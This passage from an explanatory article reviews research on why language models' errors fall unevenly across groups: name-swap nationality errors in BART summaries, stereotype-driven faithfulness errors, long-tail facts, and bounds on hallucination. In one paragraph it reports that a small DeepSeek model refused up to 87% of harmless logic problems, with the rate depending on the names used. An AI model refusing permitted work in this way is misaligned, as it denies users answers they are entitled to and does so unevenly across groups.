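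| Africa (Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania) | 3.66% | 1.60% |
| Americas (Brazil, Cuba, United States) | 2.83% | 0.62% |

The BART averages are slightly too low because they include cases in which the name and the biography come from the same country, where an error is impossible by definition. Leaving those cases out raises the error rate for Asian names to 29.2% and the rates for other regions by the same proportion.

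The regional averages hide large differences between countries. Excluding the impossible cases, BART's error rate was 35% for Korean names, 33% for Japanese and Vietnamese names, and 16% for Chinese names, slightly lower than the 18% for French names. The rate was 10% for Nigerian names and 2% for Kenyan names, while Cuban and Tanzanian names produced almost no errors that the test could count.

The error rate also depends on the biography. Ladhak and colleagues noticed that European names led to errors in 21% of Asian and African biographies, but in only 6% of American and European ones. When BART summarised a Japanese person's biography under a French name, it mentioned France 51% of the time. Their country-by-country results make it possible to compare European and Asian names in both settings:

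| | In a European biography | In an Asian biography |
|---|---|---|
| European name | 8% | 24% |
| Asian name | 31% | 30% |

Asian names in European biographies led to errors somewhat more often than European names in Asian biographies, at 31% against 24%. But most of the difference between the two groups of names in these biographies comes from cases where the person and the name are from the same continent. BART rarely described a German with a British name as British, but it often described a Japanese person with a Vietnamese name as Vietnamese. Perhaps European names are more interchangeable, as British and American names clearly are, since British names in American biographies led to errors only 0.3% of the time. In biographies from the Americas and Africa, however, the error rate was still about 17 points higher for Asian names than for European ones. Names from the Americas had a low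 error rate even in Asian biographies, about 4%.

### Copying and rewriting

PEGASUS made about a sixth as many errors as BART with Asian names, which the researchers attribute to PEGASUS copying more from the article. An extractive summary copies passages from the article, while an abstractive one puts the content into new sentences. Most summarisers do some of both. The researchers measured copying by density, roughly the average length of the copied passages, which was 8.5 tokens for PEGASUS and 2.0 for BART.

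A summary that copies "a former athlete from France" from the article gets the nationality right. If the model writes a new sentence instead, its choice of words depends on both the article and the associations it learned in training. After "Naoki Tsukahara was born in", the article makes "France" more likely and the name makes "Japan" more likely. The more new sentences a model writes, the more often these associations can lead to the wrong nationality.

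Copying did not make PEGASUS's summaries worse by the usual automatic measure, ROUGE-L, which scores how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference written by a person. PEGASUS scored 38.3 and BART 36.4. But PEGASUS also associated names with countries less strongly than BART did, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in nationality errors is due to copying.

The fine-tuning data also affect the errors. XSum's reference summaries often contain details that are not in the article, and a model trained on them learns to add details of its own. In Steen and Markert's tests of gender bias, a BART model fine-tuned on XSum mentioned Farai Sevenzo, a BBC contributor, 352 times in summaries of articles that did not mention him, often in a stock phrase introducing a series of letters from journalists.

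Ladhak and colleagues also fine-tuned BART on two cleaner datasets. The highest error rate for any country was around 2% with the one from CNN and the Daily Mail and around 6% with the one from the New York Times. The pre-trained model was the same each time, so its associations alone do not determine how many errors appear in the summaries.

### The link to pre-training

To measure what the models had learned before fine-tuning, the researchers had them fill in the missing country in "[Name] is a citizen of [MASK]", a task like the one they were pre-trained on. The researchers computed a score for every possible country and checked whether the person's own country scored highest. Two other wordings, such as "[Name] is from [MASK]", gave similar results.

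BART chose the right country for 71.2% of Asian names, 54.5% of European names, 35.3% of African names and 14.3% of names from the Americas. PEGASUS was less accurate for all four groups, at 44.0%, 18.5%, 15.7% and 12.3% respectively.

Ladhak and colleagues use this accuracy as their measure of intrinsic bias, so more right answers count as more bias. They reason that a name does not determine nationality, so a model that can name the country strongly associates the name with that country. This association helps a model answer a question about the real Naoki Tsukahara, and does harm only when the text is about a French athlete with that name.

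They then ranked the countries by the accuracy of this guess and by the error rate in summaries, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of countries. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 15 countries, a correlation of 0.80 means that a country's places in the two rankings typically differ by two or three.

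The correlation was 0.81 for PEGASUS. For BART, the paper gives 0.83 in the text and 0.80 in the chart. The difference is unimportant because, with so few countries, the 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.5 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.91 when the researchers fine-tuned BART on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and 0.94 when they used the New York Times. These values are not clearly higher than 0.80, but they show that the ranking of countries persisted despite a large fall in the number of errors.

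BART's accuracy and errors match less closely within Asia, although the researchers write that they match perfectly there. Korean names had the highest error rate but the third-highest accuracy, 82%, behind Vietnamese names at 92% and Japanese names at 89%. Chinese names had the lowest accuracy, 76%, and the lowest error rate.

These correlations are much stronger than those Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found between other intrinsic and extrinsic measures, probably in part because both measures here concern the same association, between a name and a country. The method of counting errors here probably also creates part of the correlation. It counted an error with a Tanzanian name only if BART mentioned Tanzania. If BART could not distinguish Tanzanian names from Kenyan ones, it would score low on both measures, even if it wrote many wrong nationalities.

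A third factor could also produce the correlation. Suppose Korean biographies on the web mention Korea unusually often. BART might then learn to associate Korean names with Korea, and separately learn to mention Korea when summarizing a Korean person's life. The two measures would rise together even if the name association did not cause the errors in the summaries. To test for causation, researchers would have to weaken the association inside the model and then count the errors again.

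The fifteen countries also provide less evidence than fifteen independent cases would. Japan, Korea and Vietnam resemble each other in ways that Japan and Brazil do not, and much of the correlation may come from a few such clusters. The three BART results are not independent either, since they share one pre-trained model and therefore one ranking by accuracy.

BART had the associations before anyone trained it to summarise, so the summaries cannot have caused them, which supports the researchers' explanation. Only the name changed in each biography, so the name must have caused the error when a summary moved a French athlete's birth to Tokyo. It is still uncertain how far the strength of the association explains why names from some countries cause more errors than others.

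### Famous people and unfamiliar names

BART's training data probably included Wikipedia, so it may have remembered some of the people whose names the researchers used. In that case, it might write that Tsukahara is Japanese because it recalls the sprinter, without having any general expectation about Japanese names. Ladhak and colleagues doubted this, since all the names came from Wikipedia but only some led to many errors. To check, they repeated the test with names from another source for five countries. Leaving out the impossible cases, BART's error rates were:

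| Country of the new name | Names from Wikipedia | Names from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| France | 18% | 3% |
| Germany | 12% | 4% |
| Japan | 33% | 19% |
| China | 16% | 27% |
| Vietnam | 33% | 33% |

The researchers conclude that recall of particular people cannot explain the pattern, because Asian names still had higher error rates. This holds for Chinese names, whose error rate rose. But the rate fell by more than four fifths for French names and more than two fifths for Japanese names, so recall may explain a good part of those errors. The Vietnamese results are not evidence either way, because they are identical for all 14 original countries in both versions of the test, which suggests that the same set of summaries appears twice.

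The disparity may be wider for people who are not famous than the main results imply. The average rate for Japan and China was 1.7 times the average for France and Germany with Wikipedia names, and about 6 times with the other names. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two lists could differ in more than fame, for example in how they spell Chinese names.

Ladhak and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the strong associations of Asian names, and did not test any of them:

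- Texts in the training data may stereotype Asian people in ways that treat a name and a nationality as inseparable.
- Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese each belong largely to one country (or, for Korean, one peninsula), whereas Swahili is the national language of both Kenya and Tanzania.
- The spelling of some groups of names may make them easier to recognise.

The very low rates for Cuba, Kenya and Tanzania fit the explanation about languages, since Cuban names are common throughout the Spanish-speaking world. The way the researchers counted errors would also produce such low rates. Finland is harder to explain by language and spelling. Most Finnish speakers live in Finland and many Finnish names are easy to recognise, yet the error rate for Finnish names was 12%, about a third of the Korean rate. The web has less text about Finns than about Japanese or Koreans, so the amount of training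 data may matter as well.

### Changing how BART is adapted

The researchers next tested whether the method of fine-tuning BART on XSum makes a difference. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of BART's parameters. Adapter tuning leaves them fixed and trains small extra layers placed between the existing ones. Last-layer tuning adjusts only the final layer of the part of BART that writes the summary.

| | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Last layer only |
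|---|---|---|---|
| Asian names | 27.10% | 12.76% | 11.58% |
| European names | 13.08% | 8.14% | 3.04% |
| African names | 3.66% | 1.37% | 1.03% |
| Names from the Americas | 2.83% | 2.06% | 0.71% |
| All names | 12.87% | 6.71% | 4.55% |
| Absolute gap, Asia minus Americas | 24.3 points | 10.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Ratio, Asia to Americas | 9.6 | 6.2 | 16.3 |
| Asian names' share of all errors | 60% | 54% | 73% |

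Adapters and last-layer tuning both produced fewer errors than full fine-tuning for every region, so the gap between regions narrowed without any region getting worse. Adapters roughly halved total errors with little loss in quality, as the ROUGE-L score fell only from 36.4 to 35.1. Last-layer tuning lowered it to 32.6.

Copying can explain some of the improvement with last-layer tuning, since density rose from 2.0 to 4.7. It cannot explain the improvement with adapters, whose summaries copied slightly less than before. Both methods leave most of the pre-trained model unchanged, so they probably would not reduce the errors so much if the pre-trained associations were enough to produce them. Full fine-tuning on XSum evidently contributes to the errors, perhaps by strengthening the model's tendency to supply details that are missing from the article.

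Ladhak and colleagues conclude that adaptation can reduce the number of errors but doesn't change their distribution across nationalities. Asian names do always have the highest error rate, followed by European names, but the two lowest regions change places with adapters, and the regions' shares of the errors change with both methods. Asian names made up about 29% of the inserted names and between 54% and 73% of the errors.

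The two methods also had different effects on the disparity. Adapters reduced the error rate by 53% for Asian names and by 27% for names from the Americas, so both the gap between the two rates and their ratio fell. Last-layer tuning reduced the rates by 57% and 75%, respectively. The gap shrank about as much as with adapters, but an error became 16 times as likely for an Asian name as for a name from the Americas, up from about 10 times.

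The ratio rose partly because errors became rarer. Under Scanlan's bell-curve assumption, if the error rate for names from the Americas falls from 2.83% to 0.71%, the rate for Asian names should fall from 27.1% to about 12.4%. With last-layer tuning, it fell to 11.58%, so the distance between the two groups barely changed on this scale. With adapters, the same calculation predicts about 22.8% for Asian names, but the actual rate was 12.76%. By this measure, the claim that the distribution is unchanged holds for last-layer tuning, at least between these two regions, but not for adapters.

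Each method had only one model, and the adapter version had already been trained by another team. Some of the differences could therefore come from the particular training runs.

Because the worst-hit regions stayed the same, Ladhak and colleagues suggest that evening out the errors may require changes to pre-training, and they call for research on this. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which followed social biases through more than 780 saved versions of models, also recommends acting during pre-training. The experiment with BART only weakly supports that recommendation, because all the adaptation methods it tested were standard ways to train a summariser. A method designed to remove the disparity might still succeed.

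### Newer models

BART and PEGASUS date from 2019 and are very small by current standards. They also have separate parts for reading an article and writing the summary, whereas most current assistants use a single network for both.

The closest replication is *AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025), which used the same biographies to test a fine-tuning method for reducing the error. For comparison, they first fine-tuned two models on XSum in the ordinary way. BART had an error rate of 13.41% for Asian names, 7.55% for European names, 0.92% for African names and 0.84% for names from the Americas. Flan-T5, a later, instruction-tuned model, had rates of 2.39%, 0.57%, 0.06% and 0.03%, in the same order.

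Both teams used BART and XSum, and Asian names were again the worst affected, but BART's error rate for them was half the original 27.10%. Differences in the training run, or in how the teams generated and scored the summaries, can therefore change the total about as much as adapters did, so exact figures from any one version of BART deserve little weight.

For Flan-T5, the gap between Asian and American names is only 2.4 points, but the ratio is about 80. That ratio is based on roughly five errors in some 15,000 summaries with American names, so a few more errors would reduce it sharply. Gupta and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made Flan-T5 more faithful, but the two models also had different pre-training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of tuning and pre-training.

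Gupta and colleagues left tests of models with a single network to future work, and no one appears to have published results of the nationality test on a current general assistant. Such models still associate names with origins. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2, on American voter records. The models' predictions from names matched voters' self-reported race in up to 84.7% of cases, and in up to 86.7% when the models also received details such as party registration. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) found that language models predict nationality from names better than programs trained specifically to do so. Their wrong predictions still tended to be countries in the right region.

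An association can remain in a model without overriding the text the model is given. Some evidence of overriding comes from Steen and Markert, who had the 2023 Llama 2 chat models summarize news articles with changed first names. The models sometimes restored a well-known person's original name or added a first name that the article did not give, producing invented names such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. Steen and Markert checked the summaries by hand and found that these two behaviors could explain most of the invented names.

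In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) reran the gender test on newer models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Claude had the worst possible score for "hallucination bias", 0.500, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.375. The score measures how unevenly the people a model invents are split between men and women, not how often it invents them. A model that invented a single person in thousands of summaries would also score 0.500. The results therefore don't show that Claude's summaries are less faithful than those of older models, and they don't cover nationality.

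Models make a different kind of error when they have to recall a name. They might, for example, replace a forgotten Japanese name with an English one. *NameBERT* (2026) tested GPT-4o for this with 1,041 factual questions whose answers are people's names. GPT-4o answered 33.6% correctly. Its accuracy differed between groups, but the wrong names came from much the same mix of origins as the right ones. GPT-4o had no text to contradict, so the result is weak evidence about summaries.

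The most recent evidence on whether models keep to the information they receive comes from a related task, explaining automated decisions such as refusing a loan. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five models a list of facts about the applicant and the effect of the most important facts on the decision. They found 19 statistically significant differences in the explanations' faithfulness between social groups or between versions of the prompt. None occurred in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most faithful models.

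In the less faithful models, expectations sometimes overrode the data, as BART's associations seem to have done. In one set of cases, a system had refused employees a promotion. One to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so GPT-4o-mini correctly described the effect of the most important fact for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

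The employee's group did not trigger the mistake. When the researchers relabelled young employees as older and left the other facts alone, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell only from 34% to 32%. But with BART, changing the name alone was enough to produce a false nationality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did better, so it is plausible that a current assistant would describe Tsukahara as French, although a list of facts may be easier to follow faithfully than a biography.

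## What in the training data makes errors fall unevenly?

Training data can make errors fall unevenly in two opposite ways. A model may learn an association about a group so strongly that it overrides the input text, which is probably why BART placed a French athlete with a Japanese name in Tokyo. Or the data may contain so little about a group that the model never learns the facts. Experiments support both explanations. The two problems need different remedies, because adding text about a group can supply missing facts but can also strengthen an association.

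### Telling the two causes apart

The most direct way to check whether a model lacks a fact is to put the fact in the prompt. Suppose a model wrongly calls a little-known Kenyan chemist Nigerian. If adding the chemist's biography to the prompt corrects the mistake, the model lacked the fact. Otherwise, something the model learned in training outweighs the biography. The prompts in the nationality experiment always included the biography, so missing facts about the person cannot explain the errors.

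The wrong answers themselves are a less reliable guide to the cause. An overriding association tends to produce the same stereotyped answer repeatedly, but missing knowledge can do the same, because a model that lacks the fact will often guess whatever is typical. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of a model that may take someone born in eighteenth-century France for a peasant because it has learned the general pattern but nothing about that person.

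A gap between groups can also arise from neither cause. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) posed logic problems about people with names from seven nationality groups, and the same problems about "X" and "Y". The names don't affect the answers, and the problems require no stored facts about anyone. For 23 of 29 models, accuracy with each group's names stayed within 4.7 percentage points of accuracy with the letters. The clearest exception was a small DeepSeek model, which scored 13 to 34 points lower with names. Its scores differed between nationalities mostly because its refusal rate varied, from 46% with Indian names to 87% with Japanese ones. On the problems it did answer, its accuracy varied only from 51% to 57%.

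### When an association overrides the text

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, tested overriding with short scenes that differed only in the characters' social attributes. In one scene, two neighbours receive distressing news, and one has to calm the other down before a coffee table gets broken. One neighbour has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and the other has wavy hair. The model must say who reacted violently, choosing among the two neighbours and two other people, such as a friend who has a guitar.

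Each scene comes in three versions. In the stereotypical version, for example, the neighbour with PTSD is the violent one. In the anti-stereotypical version, the attributes are swapped, so the neighbour with PTSD calms things down. In the neutral version, both people have the same attribute. The resulting Bias Intervention Dataset has about 11,000 items on age, gender, disability, religion and socioeconomic status. The text always determines the answer, so every mistake is a faithfulness hallucination.

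Because the versions come in matched pairs, Zhang and colleagues could use McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs where the model gets one version right and the other wrong:

X = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b is the number of pairs in which the model errs only on the first version, and c the number in which it errs only on the second. If the attributes made no difference, b and c would be about equal. A value of X above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Say that a model errs only on the version against stereotype in 60 of 1,600 pairs, and only on the stereotypical version in 30. Then X is 30² / 90 = 10, which is clearly significant, although the two error rates differ by only 1.9 percentage points.

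The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on five kinds of bias. All seven made the most errors on scenes that contradicted stereotypes and the fewest on scenes that matched them. Across the 35 combinations of model and bias, scenes that contradicted stereotypes caused significantly more errors than neutral scenes in 34 cases, and significantly more than stereotypical scenes in 32.

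The benefit of a stereotypical scene over a neutral one was less consistent. Zhang and colleagues count 19 significant differences, but their published values of X show 20. Models made significantly fewer errors on the stereotypical scenes in 18 of those comparisons and significantly more in two.

Comparing stereotypical scenes with anti-stereotypical ones gives the cleanest evidence, because both contain the same two attributes, swapped between the two people. A neutral scene gives both people the same attribute, which removes the stereotype but may also make them harder to tell apart.

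The wrong answers also fit the explanation. A model could err by picking the other neighbour, whose attribute differed from the right person's, or by picking one of the two bystanders. The version of the scene significantly affected only the first kind of mistake. Models were also about as confident when they picked the other neighbour as when they answered correctly, and more confident than when they picked a bystander. A filter for low-confidence answers would therefore miss many of the mistakes involving the other neighbour.

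GPT-4o-mini had error rates below 6% on every version but was still sensitive to the attributes. Its largest value of X was 138.7, for disability. Since X cannot exceed the difference between b and c, the model must have erred on at least 139 more scenes that contradicted a stereotype than neutral ones. Zhang and colleagues treat X as a measure of the effect's strength, but it also grows with the number of items. Many items also share a template, so they are not fully independent, and the test probably overstates the significance.

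Because the experiment used multiple-choice questions, it doesn't measure how often models would make such mistakes in ordinary writing. The stereotyped wrong answer is always among the options, whereas a model summarising the same scene might leave out who was violent, or might invent a detail that no list of options would contain. The experiment also shows that the attributes in the prompt affect the answer, but not where the models learned the association. Five of the seven models are small, and the two OpenAI models may be too. All seven had been through post-training, which could have strengthened or weakened the association.

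A single stereotyped error can misdescribe people from two groups, so these results do not by themselves show a gap between groups. A mistaken answer about the coffee table wrongly blames the neighbour with PTSD and clears the other neighbour. In a scene about mathematics, a stereotype could deny a talented girl credit and give a boy credit he has not earned. Which group suffers more errors overall depends on how often its members appear in texts that contradict the stereotype, and on which mistakes do harm.

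### From word counts to associations

An obvious source of a model's associations is how often words appear together in its training data. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared how often diseases and demographic groups are mentioned together with how models associate them. The study counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text made for training language models.

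White people were the racial group mentioned most often near 87 of the 89 diseases, and Pacific Islanders and Indigenous people were consistently mentioned least. US health statistics, available for 15 of the diseases, show a quite different pattern, with Indigenous people often having the highest rate. A model that learned who gets ill from the number of mentions would therefore misjudge which groups are most affected.

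To find out what models had learned, the researchers used two model families trained only on the Pile, Pythia and Mamba. They inserted each disease and group into ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and used the models' scores to rank the groups for each disease. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated ones about 0.

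The models' rankings had almost no correlation with real disease rates at any model size. They usually matched the counts in the Pile better, especially for gender, though only partly. The top-ranked racial group often differed between the models and the Pile. For gender, larger models' rankings matched the Pile less closely than smaller models' did. The match was also no better for diseases that the Pile mentions more often.

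Some of the mismatch comes from the measurements. The researchers could not afford software that works out what each word means in context, so "white blood cells" counted as a mention of white people. The sentence template also tests which group usually has a disease, while the health statistics measure how common the disease is within each group. White people can make up most of the patients with a disease in America even when Indigenous people are more likely to have it, because there are many more white Americans. A well-informed model could therefore reasonably give "usually white" the highest score and still be rated poorly.

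The models' scores also seem to reflect the group words themselves, because the rankings barely change between diseases such as diabetes and asthma and so contain little information about either. Pythia and Mamba ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, whereas in the Pile, Indigenous people were second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases.

*Cross-Care* suggests that the associations models make with a group resemble their training text more than they resemble the world, but that simple counts of nearby words predict those associations poorly. Researchers can get more detail by measuring co-occurrence during training.

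### Facts that are too rare to learn

Each time a fact appears in the training text, the optimisation procedure can adjust the model's parameters to fit it. A long-tail fact, one that appears rarely, produces only a few small adjustments, and later training on other text can undo them. Badhe and colleagues call this gradient dilution. Learning a common pattern, which applies in thousands of places, can also reduce the model's prediction error more than storing one chemist's nationality.

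*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) tested how models' accuracy on factual questions depends on their training data. The researchers counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models of up to 176 billion parameters answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the paper reports both correlational and causal evidence for the link. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on the rarest.

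Counting mentions in training data is difficult because a text may call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "Buffalo" or just "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) addressed this by labelling the people, places and things mentioned throughout English Wikipedia, including many of the indirect mentions. They trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on the labelled text. One model correctly answered 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appeared in the same passage, but only 7.4% of all the questions, most of which concerned rare facts.

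The number of passages that mention the subject and answer together predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one alone, or than how many people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. More passages about a person may therefore do little to improve accuracy on a particular fact about them if those passages don't also mention the answer. In this experiment, increasing the size of the model improved accuracy on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but barely helped with rarer ones.

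Models far larger than these do learn rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 recent models on 1,094 questions built from web pages that a standard quality filter would have thrown out. Reliable sources disagree on the answer to each question, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A model failed if it gave neither answer or included a wrong one. The failure rate fell from 81% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, to 8.5% for the largest, with 397 billion. The best models, including Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed between 2% and 3% of the time.

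But even Kimi K3 gave both accounts for only 52% of the questions, and it gave just one for another 45%. Models gave both more often when the less common account appeared in more documents. A one-standard-deviation increase in that number went with a 15-point rise in complete answers. This is an association, and the counts come from a public collection of web pages because the models' own training data is mostly secret. Still, it suggests that the information missing from strong models' answers is now often the less common version of a fact they otherwise get right.

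None of these experiments sorted the facts by the group of people they concern. To explain a group disparity, researchers must also show that facts about the group are rarer. The counts in *Cross-Care* are consistent with such rarity for Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders. Badhe and colleagues describe research in which models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse with culturally important events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. But facts aren't always rarer for the group one would expect. The female Nobel laureates in Rhue's test were better known online than the male ones. Developers can also make a group's facts rarer by filtering web text, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits four such filters on sentences that mention gender or origin.

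Even when a model has learned a fact about a rarely mentioned person, it can also be less likely to confirm that fact if the question begins with that person's name. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, to confirm marriages between a famous person and an obscure one. The famous person's name appeared at least 100,000 times in a version of that data, and the obscure person's fewer than 1,000 times. The model confirmed 71% of the marriages when the question began with the famous person, but only 45% when it began with the obscure one. When both people were famous, the order made no significant difference.

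The researchers suggest that well-known people more often come first in written sentences, so the model saw that order more often in training. The test used only true statements, so part of the effect could be that the model is more likely to say yes when a question opens with a familiar name. The test also counted a marriage as recognised if the model said yes to any of up to 36 combinations of the couple's names. Either way, a user who asks about the less famous person first gets a worse answer about the same marriage.

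How often a subject and an answer appear together in training data also affects whether a model will follow a prompt that contradicts that answer. Gottesman and colleagues gave their billion-parameter model a false statement followed by an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". They counted a success when the model continued with the false answer, here "Rome". The model more often kept to what it had learned when the subject and the true answer had appeared together often in training than when they had rarely done so.

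So frequent co-occurrence helps a model answer from memory but also makes it less likely to accept a different answer from the prompt. This could explain why the groups most exposed to one kind of error are not always the most exposed to the other. In BART, Asian names were strongly linked to countries and had many overriding errors. A group that the training text hardly mentions may escape those errors because the model has learned no strong association for it, but it would still get poor answers whenever the model has to rely on memory. Inoshita found signs of weaker associations for rarer groups. Language models were worse at predicting nationality from names when the nationality was rare in the test's data. Their overall accuracy largely hid this gap, which appeared when each nationality counted equally.

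### What facts seen only once imply about error rates

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. The minimum depends on the share of these facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has had only pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

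The 20% comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 200 of 1,000 statements of people's birthdays concern someone who appears only once, new people are still turning up often, and the best estimate is that about 20% of further statements would concern someone not yet seen. The number of facts seen once therefore indicates how many others the training data lacks.

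To show that the model must get the unseen birthdays wrong, Kalai and colleagues turn it into a classifier that labels statements as valid or as errors. They give it an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and it accepts any statement whose probability is above a threshold. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it cannot tell the 365 dates apart, so the classifier either accepts them all or rejects them all. Half the statements are true, so it misclassifies half either way. The researchers prove that a model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its misclassification rate, so on unseen birthdays it will err almost every time it gives a date.

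The exact result is that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability a model gives to the answers it favours and how often those answers occur. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

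Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts about group A appear once in the training data, and 40% of those about group B. Kalai and colleagues don't discuss groups, but we can infer a minimum error rate for each from their result if we treat each group's birthdays as a separate body of training data and assume that the model is well calibrated for both. With 100 million examples for each group, the formula gives a minimum of 18% for A and 38% for B.

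The two minimums alone do not prove that there will be a gap, since a poor model could get 50% wrong for both groups. But the researchers also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the minimum. In this example, such a model can have error rates of at most about 20% for A and 40% for B. So even a model that learns from its data about as well as possible would make errors around twice as often for group B, without any stereotype about it.

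The guarantee is weaker for small groups. If the data contained only one million examples about group B, the third term alone would subtract about 12 points, and the minimum would fall from 38% to 28%. The real error rate would not fall, because less data only makes the estimate less certain. Real models may also make more errors than the formula's minimum. Gottesman's models struggled even with facts that appeared in dozens of passages, not only with those that appeared once.

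*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship between false statements and facts seen only once in controlled simulations. The rate of false statements started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of such facts. Repeating about 6% of the training examples cut that rate by up to half but made the model less well calibrated. This fits the formula, which allows fewer errors only if miscalibration, δ, grows.

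Collecting more text about group B would not necessarily help. The share of facts seen once falls if the new text repeats facts already there, but it can stay the same or rise if the text adds people who each appear once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains the original version of the result, notes that the share of things seen exactly once often stays constant as a collection of text grows.

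The result covers only part of what models do. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) stresses the difference between arbitrary facts and systematic ones. Systematic facts follow from rules, so a model could get them right without having seen them. Nationality is somewhere in between, because a person's name is a clue to it but doesn't determine it. Post-training can also teach a model to say it doesn't know, which avoids the error without supplying the fact.

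### Which part of a gap more data can remove

Some errors would remain even with unlimited data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error rate into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available.
- Bias, which here is a statistical term and has nothing to do with prejudice, is the extra error from a method that systematically misses the best prediction, such as fitting a straight line to a curve.
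- Variance is the extra error that arises because the model learned from one limited sample of data, and another sample would have led to different predictions.

The gap between two groups is then the sum of their differences in noise, bias, and variance. (For yes-or-no predictions, the variance part needs an adjustment because an unstable model is sometimes right by luck.) More data of the same kind reduces the variance, a more flexible model reduces the bias, and only new information about each case, such as an extra test result for a patient, can reduce the noise.

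In the first section's example, a summariser had error rates of 2% for group A and 8% for group B. Suppose those rates divide up as follows:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| Bias | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5 points |
| Variance | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5 points |
| Total error rate | 2.0% | 8.0% | 6.0 points |

Unlimited data would remove the variance and leave error rates of 1.5% and 4%. The gap would shrink from 6 percentage points to 2.5, and the ratio from 4 to about 2.7, without making results worse for group A. A better model could then remove the bias. Only the remaining gap of one percentage point is a limit of the kind Than describes, where equal error rates would require making results worse for group A.

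To estimate how much more data would help, one can train a model on increasingly large samples and fit a curve to each group's errors:

error rate = floor + a / n^b,

where n is the number of training examples, and a and b describe how fast the errors fall. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag tested whether more training data narrows gaps in error rates between groups, using ordinary prediction models rather than language models. One model used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men, a gap of 6 points. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people had cut this gap by 40%, and curves fitted to the results suggested that unlimited data would reduce it to about 4 points. But the model also wrongly predicted a high income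 for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women, and the curves suggested that this gap would remain at about 8 points even with unlimited data.

In one study, researchers predicted the ratings of book reviews from their text. The mean squared error was 0.358 when the author was a woman and 0.224 when the author was a man. Curves of error against the amount of training data suggested that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender could close the gap completely.

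A group with little data doesn't always have the most errors. In one study that used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict deaths in intensive care, white patients made up 71% of the data, but Hispanic patients, at 3.4%, had the lowest error rate. Black patients had about the same death rate as Hispanic patients but a very different error rate. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A hospital could use such gaps to decide where to collect more data or more detailed information.

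Measuring the three parts for a large language model would take a lot of computing power, since estimating variance involves training repeatedly on different samples. But the division helps separate the two causes of uneven errors. Missing facts behave like variance, because another sample of text might have included them. Associations that override facts would probably persist with a larger sample, since more web text of the same kind would still put Japanese names next to Japan. To weaken these associations, a developer would have to change what the text contains or how the model learns from it.

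### When the model has the fact but not the language

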